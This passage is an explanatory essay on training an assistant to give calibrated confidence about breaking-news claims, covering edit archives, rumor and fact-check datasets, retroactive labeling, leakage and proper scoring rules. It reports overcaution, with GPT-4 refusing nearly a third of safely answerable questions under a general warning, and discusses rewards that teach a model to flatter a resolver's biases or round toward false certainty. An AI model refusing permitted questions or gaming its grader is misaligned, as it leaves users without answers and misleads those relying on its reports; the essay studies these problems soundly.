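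Such an archive is useful for training mainly because it preserves what readers could see at a particular time. A developer can show the model the 4 p.m. version of an article and be fairly sure that it contains nothing from that evening. She still has to separate changes of fact from the far more common changes of wording.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues worked with professional journalists to sort edits by purpose in *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024). Factual edits add, remove or change events, quotations, documents or eyewitness accounts, or correct an error. Style edits change the tone, grammar or emphasis. Narrative edits change the background, analysis or anecdotes, and a fourth group holds everything else. Eleven annotators labeled more than 9,200 sentence pairs from 507 pairs of article versions. The researchers trained a model on these labels and ran it over the larger archive. It classed 644,243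 edited sentences as style, 411,292 as narrative and 102,499 as factual, so factual edits made up only about 9% of the total for these three groups.

This sorting identifies almost no corrections. The annotators' instructions rightly put rising death counts under event updates, and they reserved the label "Correction" for sentences whose earlier version contained a factual error. The model applied that label to 47 of about 1.46 million edited sentences, compared with 56,098 that it labeled as changes to events. Journalists surely fixed more than 47 mistakes, but the model was poor at the detailed categories, and rare ones were especially hard for it to learn. The sentences also don't always contain enough information to identify a correction. When "14" becomes "9", the two versions show that the number fell but not why, so a revision history can show that a claim changed, and when, without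 showing whether it had been false.

The researchers next tested whether a model or a person could predict, from the older version alone, which sentences would get a factual update. They tried two general OpenAI models, a smaller model (Longformer) that they trained for the task, and a former journalist with four years of experience in major newsrooms.

| Predictor | F1, sentence alone | F1, full article |
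|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Longformer, trained for the task | 21.2% | 25.4% |
| Former journalist | 41.2% | not tested |

These scores are out of date, since every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. The journalist's score is a better guide to how hard the task is. She was experienced and still found it hard, partly because it is a matter of chance whether an editor returns to a sentence. But she was only one person, and she saw none of the surrounding article. In an easier test from the 2022 study, predicting whether an article would change at all, five journalists scored 80.1% and the best model scored 77.6%.

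Some sentences were much easier to predict than others. In a sample of 100, 50% of the sentences with a factual update described a recent event and 28% contained a statistic, compared with 8% of the other sentences in each case. Sentences about historical events rarely changed. Of the sentences the trained model rated most likely to change, 74% did. These high-confidence sentences included "There are no immediate reports of casualties" and "His trial has not yet started."

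Both were presumably true when the outlets published them. The model had learned which facts go out of date, which is a different skill from recognizing which reports are wrong. The two skills may overlap for casualty counts, which often change both because they go out of date and because early reports are wrong, but a model trained only to predict edits would assign low confidence to an accurate statement that a trial hadn't started.

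Knowing which facts go out of date is still useful to an assistant that has retrieved an old article. Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence from an older version of an article and asked it questions, without showing it the newer version. For a sentence about the White House being on lockdown after a vehicle hit a security barrier, a safe question might be what the vehicle struck, and a risky one might be whether the user could visit now. GPT-4 could answer or abstain by saying that it lacked up-to-date information. The researchers varied the warning in its instructions and recorded how often it abstained.

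| Warning given to GPT-4 | Safe questions | Possibly outdated | Probably outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same general warning every time | 30.0% | 87.1% | 98.8% |
| Predicted chance of a factual update | 10.6% | 74.1% | 95.9% |
| Whether a factual update really happened | 12.4% | 75.9% | 94.1% |

With the general warning, GPT-4 refused nearly a third of the questions it could safely have answered. The predictions reduced this to about a tenth and barely changed its caution on questions that were probably outdated. This is close to provisionality, because the model's doubt was more concentrated on the claims that deserved it. Encouragingly, the predictions worked about as well as knowing the truth, despite their low F1 scores.

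The accuracy scores are less impressive. On safe questions, GPT-4 made the right choice 52.9% of the time with the general warning and 59.4% with the predictions. On probably outdated questions, the gain was smaller, from 64.7% to 67.1%. The grading may also be unreliable. Without a warning, GPT-4 answered every question, but the grader (also GPT-4) marked this as the right choice on only 55.9% of the supposedly safe ones. It must have marked abstaining as the right choice on the other 44%, so either the questions were not as safe as intended or the grader made many mistakes.

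The experiment changed GPT-4's instructions and gave it no rewards, so it does not show that training on later outcomes works. It also allowed only a direct answer or a refusal, so GPT-4 could not give a provisional figure with its source.

### Rumors that journalists labeled

A developer needs a verdict on whether a claim was true, as well as a change in its wording. The PHEME project supplied verdicts for rumors on Twitter. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) defined a rumor as a circulating story whose truth is in doubt, so a rumor can turn out to be true. They followed nine events in 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news, including the Sydney café siege, the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. The other four began with specific rumors, such as a false one that Prince would play a secret show in Toronto.

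Journalists on the team alerted the researchers when an event began, and the researchers collected tweets as it unfolded. Once people broadly agreed on the facts, the journalists went through the widely shared tweets, marked which ones contained rumors and grouped those about the same story. They then judged whether each story had proved true, proved false or remained unverified, and where they could, marked the tweet that settled it. The researchers analyzed 330 conversation threads in detail. The rumor was true in 159, false in 68 and unverified in 103.

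True rumors took a median of about 2 hours to resolve, and false ones more than 14, so a developer who stops collecting verdicts after a few hours will have too many true claims. One official statement may be enough to confirm a rumor, but disproving one can mean waiting. For example, when Vladimir Putin disappeared from public view in March 2015, rumors that he was ill or dead persisted until he reappeared on the eleventh day.

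Both medians probably understate the real delay. The journalists found a tweet that settled the rumor for only 129 of the 227 threads with a true or false verdict. The other 98 may have been resolved outside Twitter, or after the researchers stopped collecting. A developer should not treat the 103 unverified threads as false, because nobody established what happened. Training should neither reward nor penalize an assistant for doubting those rumors.

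PHEME also supports the case for waiting before grading an answer. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organizations' tweets about the rumors tended to sound certain and include evidence, but often contained unverified information that led to false rumors. Ordinary users tended to support every rumor that was still unverified, so their reactions were little help in judging which were true.

The dataset is too small and too old to train a current assistant. Its 330 threads cover only 140 separate stories, and any current model's training data already includes how the Germanwings crash happened. A larger PHEME archive contains 1,972 rumors from the five breaking events, of which 1,008 were true, 393 false and 571 unverified, according to *ISBC* (2026). It is also too old. PHEME's method is more useful than its data, since a team of journalists could repeat it for this month's events.

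### Fact-check archives

Fact-checkers have produced far more verdicts than PHEME's journalists did. Many use ClaimReview, a shared format that records the claim, who made it, when and where it appeared, and the verdict. *VeriTaS* (2026) gathered 398,327 ClaimReview records going back to 2016. *FACTors* (2025) contains 118,112 English-language claims from 39 fact-checking organizations, published over three decades.

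PolitiFact's archive, which *Enhancing Social Media Rumor Detection* (2025) puts at 23,930 articles, is especially useful because it gives both the date of a statement and the date of the fact check. A developer could set the cutoff time just after the first date and use the second as a rough settling time. The developer would also need the evidence that was available between those dates. *VeriTaS* identified the original web address for about 92% of the places where claims appeared but an archived copy for only about 40%, and the original pages may have changed or disappeared since.

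The bigger difficulty is that fact-checkers choose claims that seem doubtful, so most of their verdicts are "false". *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzes 214,646 ClaimReview entries from 2019 to 2024, of which 76.3% were false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. The balance is very different in the rumor datasets, including a newer one in *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), whose annotators worked from fact-checking sites and news agencies.

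| Dataset | True | False | True, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, threads studied in detail | 159 | 68 | 70% |
| PHEME, larger archive | 1,008 | 393 | 72% |
| Multi-domain rumor dataset | 1,725 | 1,656 | 51% |
| ClaimReview entries, 2019–2024 | 4.3% | 76.3% | 5% |

A model that rejected every claim would be right about 95% of the time on the ClaimReview entries with a clear verdict, but only 28% of the time on the larger PHEME archive. A developer who trained mainly on fact checks would therefore reward a model for reflexively disbelieving claims, as ChatGPT did with the Maduro raid. These percentages don't measure how often ordinary early reports turn out to be wrong, because each depends on how somebody selected the claims.

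The verdicts can also change. Brautović and colleagues sampled fact-checkers' corrections and found that 37% came within 24 hours of publication, but 26% came after a week or more, some of them months later. Most of the corrections were minor, but a developer should check for late revisions before treating a verdict as final.

The supply of new fact checks is less secure than it was. Google stopped supporting ClaimReview in its search results in 2025, saying it wanted to simplify the page (UTS, 2025). Bill Adair of Duke University, who has long promoted the format, urged fact-checkers to keep using it, partly because it might help inform AI search results (Poynter, 2025). The number of active fact-checking projects has fallen from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). More than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025, and only 10 started.

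A developer could avoid much of this selection by starting with ordinary reports instead of suspicious ones. She could draw a random sample of claims from saved early versions of articles, then check each against later evidence. If 3.5% of them were false, as in the invented example above, she would need a sample of nearly 2,900 to find 100 false claims. Most of the others would turn out to be true, but they would still be useful because they would teach a model to report an arrest without a warning. To save effort, she could add false claims from corrections and labeled rumors, provided she kept track of how many she had added. Otherwise the model would learn that early reports are wrong far more often than they are.

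## Labeling old claims once the facts are known

After sampling early claims, a developer needs a verdict on each. Retroactive labeling attaches that verdict, the settled label, to the claim as it stood at the cutoff time. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a forecasting question's cutoff time the question date and its settling time the resolution date.

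### The procedure

For the invented derailment, the work has six steps.

1. **Freeze the evidence.** The developer saves the articles, posts and official statements that an assistant could have found at 4 p.m., two hours after the crash, and adds nothing newer.
2. **Extract the claims.** She copies each checkable statement from the saved text with its exact wording, source and time. "At least 14 people died" must not turn into "14 people died", because a final count of 16 would fit one and contradict the other.
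3. **Write the settling rule.** Before anyone looks at later evidence, she writes down what would make each claim true or false, and whose evidence counts. Claim B is true if the official count includes at least 14 people who had died by 4 p.m. A passenger who dies in hospital the next day therefore doesn't count.
4. **Wait.** Every claim gets the same waiting period, including those that seem obvious after an hour.
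5. **Resolve.** A resolver, who may be a person or a model, reads the rule and the later evidence and decides. The resolver never sees the assistant's answer.
6. **Record the label and the settling time.** The settling time is the date of the earliest evidence that satisfies the rule.

Suppose a court filing on day 16 confirms that police were holding a man at 4 p.m. on the day of the crash, and the coroner publishes a final count of 9 on day 23. Claim A gets the label "true" with a settling time of day 16, and claim B gets "false" with a settling time of day 23. The label on A covers only custody, so a claim about the man's guilt would need its own rule.

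The resolver must not see the assistant's answer, because a persuasive answer could influence the label. A resolver who reads a fluent explanation of why early tolls are usually too high may be more likely to call this one false, and training would then reward the assistant for being persuasive.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, built 5,620 forecasting questions along these lines. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff time, discarded articles with missing or ambiguous timestamps, and generated each question using only text from before the cutoff. A separate Gemini model that stayed fixed during training then read later articles and determined the outcome without seeing any predictions. Because the questions asked about future events, the researchers did not have to extract claims from confused first reports, which is the least tested part of the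 procedure for news.

The settling time needs to be recorded carefully because official verdicts often come after the facts are known. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, a bet closes only after a period in which anyone can challenge the proposed outcome. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the bet's rule. If the recorded date is too late, a model may be able to look up the result it is supposed to predict. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) let models search for material up to the day before each question's recorded resolution date. For one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated the last permitted day, so a model could find the result.

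### Four labels

True and false are not enough. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket bet on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which ended with two declared winners although the system could mark only one outcome as true. News claims also go out of date, and some never get an answer. Four labels cover most cases:

| Label | Example from the derailment | Effect on an answer given at 4 p.m. |
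|---|---|---|
| True | A person is in custody | Confidence gains reward |
| False | At least 14 people died | Confidence loses reward |
| Overtaken by events | The line is closed | Same as true |
| Never settled | The driver was looking at his phone | Confidence has no effect on reward |

The line was closed at 4 p.m. and reopened four days later, so an assistant that reported the closure that afternoon was right. The separate label lets the developer build a second example from the same claim, with a cutoff time a week later. In that example, an assistant that still says the line is closed should be penalized.

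If a driver's phone burned in a crash, nobody may ever know whether the driver was using it. A claim that stays unsettled, like the rumors labeled unverified in PHEME, should not affect the reward. Scoring it as half true would teach the model to give such claims a 50% probability regardless of the evidence.

Fact-checking datasets offer ready-made labels. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) tests a fact-checking system on AVeriTeC, a dataset that sorts 4,568 real claims into supported, refuted, conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and not enough evidence. These verdicts describe the available evidence, which changes. At 4 p.m. there was not enough evidence for the rumor that the train was speeding, but investigators later found that it was. A developer who uses these categories must label each claim by the evidence available at the settling time.

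### What discarding loses

Turtel and colleagues discarded every question that their resolver could not settle with high confidence. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also removes the hard cases.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured the tradeoff between accuracy and coverage on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Three language models read the same evidence and voted on what had happened, with votes weighted by confidence. The result matched Kalshi's verdict 83.43% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.87% on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, which implies about 71% on the rest. When the models debated before voting, overall accuracy fell to about 76%, because models with the right answer often abandoned it after reading a confident wrong one.

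The three models were GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, and current models would presumably make fewer mistakes. The differences in accuracy between subjects are likely to last longer. Accuracy exceeded 92% for sports and financial questions but stayed below 67% for questions about companies and cryptocurrency. A similar filter on news claims would keep plenty of match results and stock prices but lose many claims about war casualties, the causes of accidents and suspects who were never charged. Readers probably need well-placed doubt most on those subjects.

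Discarding can also change the share of true claims. Suppose a sample contains 600 true and 400 false claims, and the resolver is confident about 90% of the true ones but only half of the false ones. The developer keeps 540 true and 200 false claims, so 73% of her labels are "true" although only 60% of the original sample is true. To detect this, she should keep a list of the discarded claims and pay people to investigate a random sample of them. In this example, they would find that about 23% of the discards were true, and she could then give more weight to the false claims she kept.

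### Why early verdicts are too often "true"

Waiting causes a similar distortion, even when the resolver never makes a mistake, because false claims tend to take longer to settle. In the same example, the 600 true claims might have a median resolution time of 2 hours and the 400 false claims a median of 14, roughly as in PHEME's Twitter rumors. If each kind settles at a constant rate, so that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the share of that kind still open after *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is its median.

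After 5 hours, 494 of the true claims have settled and 17.7% are still open. Only 88 of the false claims have settled, and 78.1% are still open. A developer who collects labels then gets 582, of which 85% are "true".

| Hours waited | True claims settled | False claims settled | True, among settled claims | True, among open claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 494 | 88 | 85% | 25% |
| 14 | 595 | 200 | 75% | 2% |
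| 48 | 600 | 363 | 62% | almost none |
| 168 | 600 | 400 | 60% | none left |

A model trained on the five-hour labels would learn to trust early reports far too much. It would do worst on the claims that were still unsettled, only a quarter of which are true.

An assistant could also legitimately use some of the information in the last column. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that a delay is itself informative. For example, a customer who hasn't bought anything by day seven is less likely to buy at all. Likewise, if a claim has circulated for a day and nobody in a position to confirm it has done so, that silence is evidence against it. The model can learn this only if its frozen evidence includes the time each claim first appeared.

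The formula assumes a constant rate, which fits the PHEME data poorly. Zubiaga and colleagues found that many false rumors stayed unresolved for at least ten hours, and those that were resolved often took 15 to 20. The formula therefore probably overestimates how many false claims settle early. If only 20 false claims, rather than 88, had settled after five hours, 96% of the labels would be "true". These times come from Twitter rumors, and official death tolls can take weeks to settle.

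Online advertisers have faced a similar problem for years when training models to predict which clicks lead to purchases, because some customers buy days after clicking. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes how a click enters the training data as a "no" if the customer hasn't bought yet. A developer makes the same mistake if she labels a claim false because nobody has confirmed it yet. According to *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023), the earliest method for the problem assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution. Later methods estimated the delays without assuming a particular distribution, or gave the available labels different weights.

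For news, the simplest remedy is a fixed waiting period that is long enough for nearly all claims to settle. In the example, a week would be enough, but five hours would be too short, because 85% of the labels would still be "true". The developer must also hold back claims that settle early until the waiting period ends. If she adds each claim to the training set as soon as it settles, the newest part of the set will always contain too many true ones. For real death tolls, the wait might have to be two or three months. That delay seems acceptable, because the reliability of first casualty counts is unlikely to change much in that time.

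A developer who can't wait that long can use a weighting method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. She divides each settled claim's weight by the probability that a claim of its kind would have settled by then. After five hours, each settled true claim counts as 1/0.823, or 1.21 claims, and each settled false claim as 1/0.219, or 4.56. The weighted totals match the original 600 true and 400 false claims, apart from rounding.

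These weights must differ by verdict. Overall, 58% of the claims have settled, but weighting each of them by 1/0.58 would enlarge both groups equally and leave the share of true claims at 85%. To learn how long true and false claims each take to settle, the developer needs older claims that she followed to the end, so she has to wait at least once. If the delay curve is wrong, the weights will be too. For example, if only 20 false claims had settled and she still counted each as 4.56, the weighted share of true claims would be 87%. Gaikwad similarly assumes in the theoretical guarantees that the learner already knows how likely an open case is to turn out positive, and lists estimating this from incomplete data as an open problem. The fixed wait seems the better default, with weights for subjects in which some claims take years to settle.

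A developer can also pay a researcher to settle some claims sooner. For example, a coroner may have a final death count that no newspaper has printed, and the researcher can phone to ask for it. If the researcher picks which claims to investigate at random, the extra labels won't be skewed toward claims that are easy to check.

### Later knowledge in old evidence

The settled label should include later knowledge, but the evidence shown to the model must not. Researchers call it leakage when later knowledge gets into the evidence. Leakage makes a model look better in a test than it is. In training it could do lasting harm by rewarding the model for confidence based on clues that a live user's search won't return, for example two hours after a crash.

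Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for information from after the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly indicated the outcome, and for 41%, at least one revealed it outright. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

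They then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. With pages free of later information, the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no search at all (0.244) and hardly better than answering 50% every time (0.25). With the pages that revealed the answer, it scored 0.108. Nearly all of its apparent skill on these questions came from leakage, though the average effect over all 393 questions would be smaller.

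The later information got through in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 kept that date while its editors added launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The model could also learn the answer from an omission, since a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war showed that none had started before 2024.

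Fact-checking has the same problem, and it is closer to answering news questions than forecasting is. When Putta and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web without a date limit, it often found the fact-check article that the dataset's verdict came from.

News needs finer control than either of these. If the cutoff is 4 p.m. on the day of the derailment, a filter that works by calendar day would admit everything that news sites published until midnight. A live blog that opened at 2:30 p.m. may include that evening's revised toll but still carry its original timestamp. The developer therefore needs copies that an archive saved before 4 p.m., without the page elements that load new headlines.

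Where such copies don't exist, a second check on the content helps. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 300 forecasting questions, once with only a date filter and once with an additional model that removed results containing information from after the cutoff. The additional model was not given the question or the answer, so it could not favor results that pointed to the correct answer. The extra check lowered scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points out of 100. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main test were only 11 points apart.

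Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because the check removed nearly 60% of the results, including harmless ones such as schedules of future events. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed the check, 1.37% still contained later facts. A model that reads eight results per question could therefore be exposed to a leak on up to 11% of questions.

Even when no page contains later information, the choice of pages can leak it, because today's search engines reflect what later became important. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. In a replay of the derailment, a modern search engine might rank the one local site that doubted the toll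 above the five that repeated it. Searching a frozen archive by simple word matching avoids this, but the results are less relevant.

A question written with hindsight can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset of questions generated from later news. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the fact that it was asked nearly gives away the answer. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

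A news developer would make a similar mistake if she found claims by working back from corrections, because any question about a death toll would be a sign that the toll is false. She can prevent this by extracting every checkable claim from the frozen articles before anyone looks for outcomes.

Finally, the model's training data may already cover the event. Events that happened after the developer released the model are safest, because stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described the presidents' meeting on 15 November. It might have inferred the date from earlier reports, but leaving a margin of a few months has little downside.

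### When the label is wrong

Suppose a claim has probability *q* of being true, and the resolver gives the wrong label with probability *e*, whichever way the truth lies. The label will be "true" if the claim is true and the resolver gets it right, or if the claim is false and the resolver gets it wrong. The probability of a "true" label is therefore

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*.

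A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting this number instead of *q*, because the grader compares the report only with the label. If 5% of labels are wrong, the best report for an arrest falls from 0.95 to 0.905, while the best report for an early death toll falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. Random errors move every report toward 0.5, and they change justifiably confident reports the most.

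At an error rate of 10%, the best report for the arrest is 0.86. In the earlier example with five scores, a flat statement beat a hedged one only above 0.875, so the assistant would start hedging on arrests only because of the resolver's mistakes. High-stakes reassurance is affected at even lower error rates. With 5% of labels wrong, the best report can't exceed 0.95, which is below the 0.99 needed by the woman living near the chlorine tank.

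Based on Kota's figures, if the three models' errors were symmetric, training on all their verdicts would lower the best report for the arrest from 0.95 to 0.80. Training only on the unanimous, confident verdicts would lower it to 0.93 but discard more than half of the examples. A developer who knows the labels' error rate *e* can instead undo the distortion by calculating (*r* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*) from the model's report *r*. She can estimate *e* by having experts recheck a few hundred randomly chosen labels.

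This correction fails when the errors are mostly in one direction, as they often will be in news. Suppose the resolver labels every claim "true" unless a newspaper has corrected it, and so mislabels 98% of false claims, as in the earlier example. The best report for an early toll then rises from 0.60 to 0.992.

Hiding the model's predictions from the resolver prevents the model from flattering or persuading it, but the model can still learn the resolver's predictable biases. If the resolver consistently favors police accounts, for example, the model can learn that the police are always right. Turtel and colleagues' claim that a resolver that never sees the predictions adds only noise to the rewards therefore doesn't hold for such biases. Adding more AI resolvers gives limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Kota's test, the correlation between the errors of any two models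 was between 0.53 and 0.69. Having people check the claims where such a bias is likely would probably catch more errors.

### When official sources are a party

Some claims stay in dispute because the people best placed to settle them took part in the event. Polymarket faced such a case after the Maduro raid. Its users had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the US would invade Venezuela in 2026. The company announced that capturing Maduro did not count as an invasion, according to Quartz. The bet required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and President Trump's statement that the US would "run" the country was not enough by itself. Some bettors accused the company of redefining "invade" after the fact.

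The rule depended on intent, and the main source of evidence about American intent was the US government, which had its own reasons to prefer one word over another. Polymarket also issued its clarification after everybody knew what had happened. A bet on whether Maduro would be in US custody by 31 January caused much less trouble. It spiked at about 4:20 a.m. Eastern time, around when Trump announced the capture, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026). The US government was involved there too, but it could hardly have kept up a false claim that it was holding a head of state.

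A source's involvement is therefore a reason to ask what it would gain from a false statement and how soon others would expose one. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile landed outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that it had hit open ground. More than $14 million in Polymarket bets depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. One reader told Fabian that the town and the ambulance service had since corrected their accounts, and that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. But the Israeli military had told Fabian that a warhead hit the ground, and footage showed an explosion too large for a fragment, as Fabian recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*. An army has more reason to exaggerate its interceptions than its failures,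 so its admission of a miss deserves extra weight.

Some of the bettors then tried to change the evidence. They circulated a forged email in which Fabian agreed to a correction, and one offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change his report. Others threatened to kill him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that The Washington Post reviewed one of the threats. Fabian did not change his report. No bets would depend on a training label, so the pressure should be weaker, but a label that rests on one reporter's account is still vulnerable to it.

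Prediction markets are a risky source of ready-made labels for such claims. When someone challenges a proposed outcome on Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA's system draw a challenge, according to Kota, but those are the hard cases. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that large token holders can influence the result. Loose wording adds to the risk. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent".

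Unlike a betting site, a developer doesn't have to pay anyone, so she can leave a claim unsettled. She can prefer claims about acts ("US forces are holding Maduro") to claims about what to call them ("the US has invaded Venezuela"). To settle a claim, she can require either a source with no stake in the answer or an admission that hurts the source making it. If the wording turns out to be ambiguous, she should label the claim "never settled" instead of revising the rule once the outcome is known.

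Suppose the count of 9 deaths in the derailment came from the railway company, which faces lawsuits, while a group of survivors published a list of 15 names. Under such a rule, claim B would stay open, not be labeled false, until the coroner or the hospitals supplied a count. If they never did, the assistant would be neither rewarded nor penalized for its confidence in a toll of 14. The narrower claim that the company puts the toll at 9 would be true from the day the company announced it.

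## Scoring an answer against the later outcome

A settled label records only whether a claim was true. To train a model with it, a developer needs a rule that turns the label and the model's earlier confidence into a reward. Some natural rules train the model to be overconfident even when every label is right. Scoring is easiest when the model gives a probability, as forecasting models do, and harder when it answers in prose.

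### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

Let *p* be the probability that the model reports for a claim, and *y* the settled label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². A model that reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false. The score is a penalty, so a developer who needs a reward uses its negative. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, and it is still the most common way to evaluate forecasters, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026).

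If a model assigns probability *p* to a claim being true, its log score is −ln *p* if the claim turns out to be true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it turns out to be false. This penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the wrong outcome approaches 1.

Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities that really govern the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a claim is true with probability *q*, the expected score of reporting *p* is

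*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the model can change only (*p* − *q*)². This is zero when *p* equals *q*, and any other report adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty. For the log score, the slope of the expected penalty is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*, which is also zero only at *p* = *q*.

Suppose the evidence for claim A from the derailment, that a person is in custody, is weaker than before. Only one local site has reported the arrest, and 70% of such reports prove true.

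| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.935 |

The honest report, 0.7, has the best expected score under both rules. Answering 0.5 raises the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.04 (0.2 squared), and answering 0.95 raises it by 0.0625 (0.25 squared). This works even if nobody knows that *q* is 0.7. The grader uses only the outcomes, recorded as ones and zeros, and over many such claims the model gets the most reward by answering 0.7.

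The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. Reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.90 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0081, and so does reporting 0.59 when the true probability is 0.50. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.144 for the first error and 0.016 for the second. For the woman living near the chlorine tank, the first error is much more dangerous, which is an argument for the log score. Other proper scoring rules are most sensitive to errors in other probability ranges, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as training rewards.

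The log score gives an infinite penalty for reporting a probability of zero for a true claim. A floor prevents this by never counting the probability given to the real outcome as less than, say, 0.01, but the rule is then no longer proper, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*, a method for training forecasting models. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.098, but a report of 100% has one of only 0.092, because the floor limits the penalty for being wrong. The model would learn to round 98% up to 100%. Limiting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 before scoring avoids this. The Brier score is the safer default because it needs neither fix.

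### Rewards that teach false certainty

If a developer gives one point for each true assertion and nothing for a false one, asserting a claim with probability *q* of being true earns *q* points on average. This is never negative, so the model can maximize its expected score by asserting every rumor it finds.

The rule 1 − |*p* − *y*| gives a model an incentive to round its probabilities, even though the reward falls steadily as the report moves away from the outcome. For claim A, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which rises until *p* reaches 1. It is 0.58 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.70 for complete certainty. To maximize its expected reward, a model should round every probability above one half up to 1 and every probability below it down to 0. Even if it had learned from perfect labels, it would state the early death toll as certain when the toll had only a 60% chance of being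 right. Squaring the distance removes this incentive.

Training software can undo that. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction doesn't change the best report but that the division can. If the reports cluster around 0.7, their Brier scores differ less when the claim proves true than when it proves false, so dividing by the standard deviation gives true claims more relative weight in training. For a large group of such reports, the formula in *AlphaBet* gives a new target of about 0.85. Once the reports reach 0.85, the target is about 0.93, and it keeps moving toward certainty. Leaving out the division fixes this. When Ye and colleagues put it back, the model's probabilities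 got worse but its favored outcome was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Does the final outcome punish justified doubt?

A model that gave the toll of 14 a 60% chance at hour two had, by assumption, judged the evidence correctly. It still receives a penalty of 0.36 when the toll falls to 9, while a model that dismissed the toll of 14 for no good reason receives almost none. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, object that scoring against the final outcome "forces the model to act as an oracle", and they compare models with the average human forecast instead. But a group of human forecasters is rarely available two hours after a crash, and forecasters who had read the same five news sites might repeat the sites' mistake.

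The objection is correct about single cases, and it is stronger than it first looks, because the more cautious model usually scores worse. Claim A has a 70% chance of being true. If one model reports 0.70 and another reports 0.95, the overconfident model scores better by 0.0875 when the claim proves true, which happens seven times in ten. In the other three cases it scores worse by 0.4125. Over ten such claims, it typically gains a total of 0.61 and loses 1.24.

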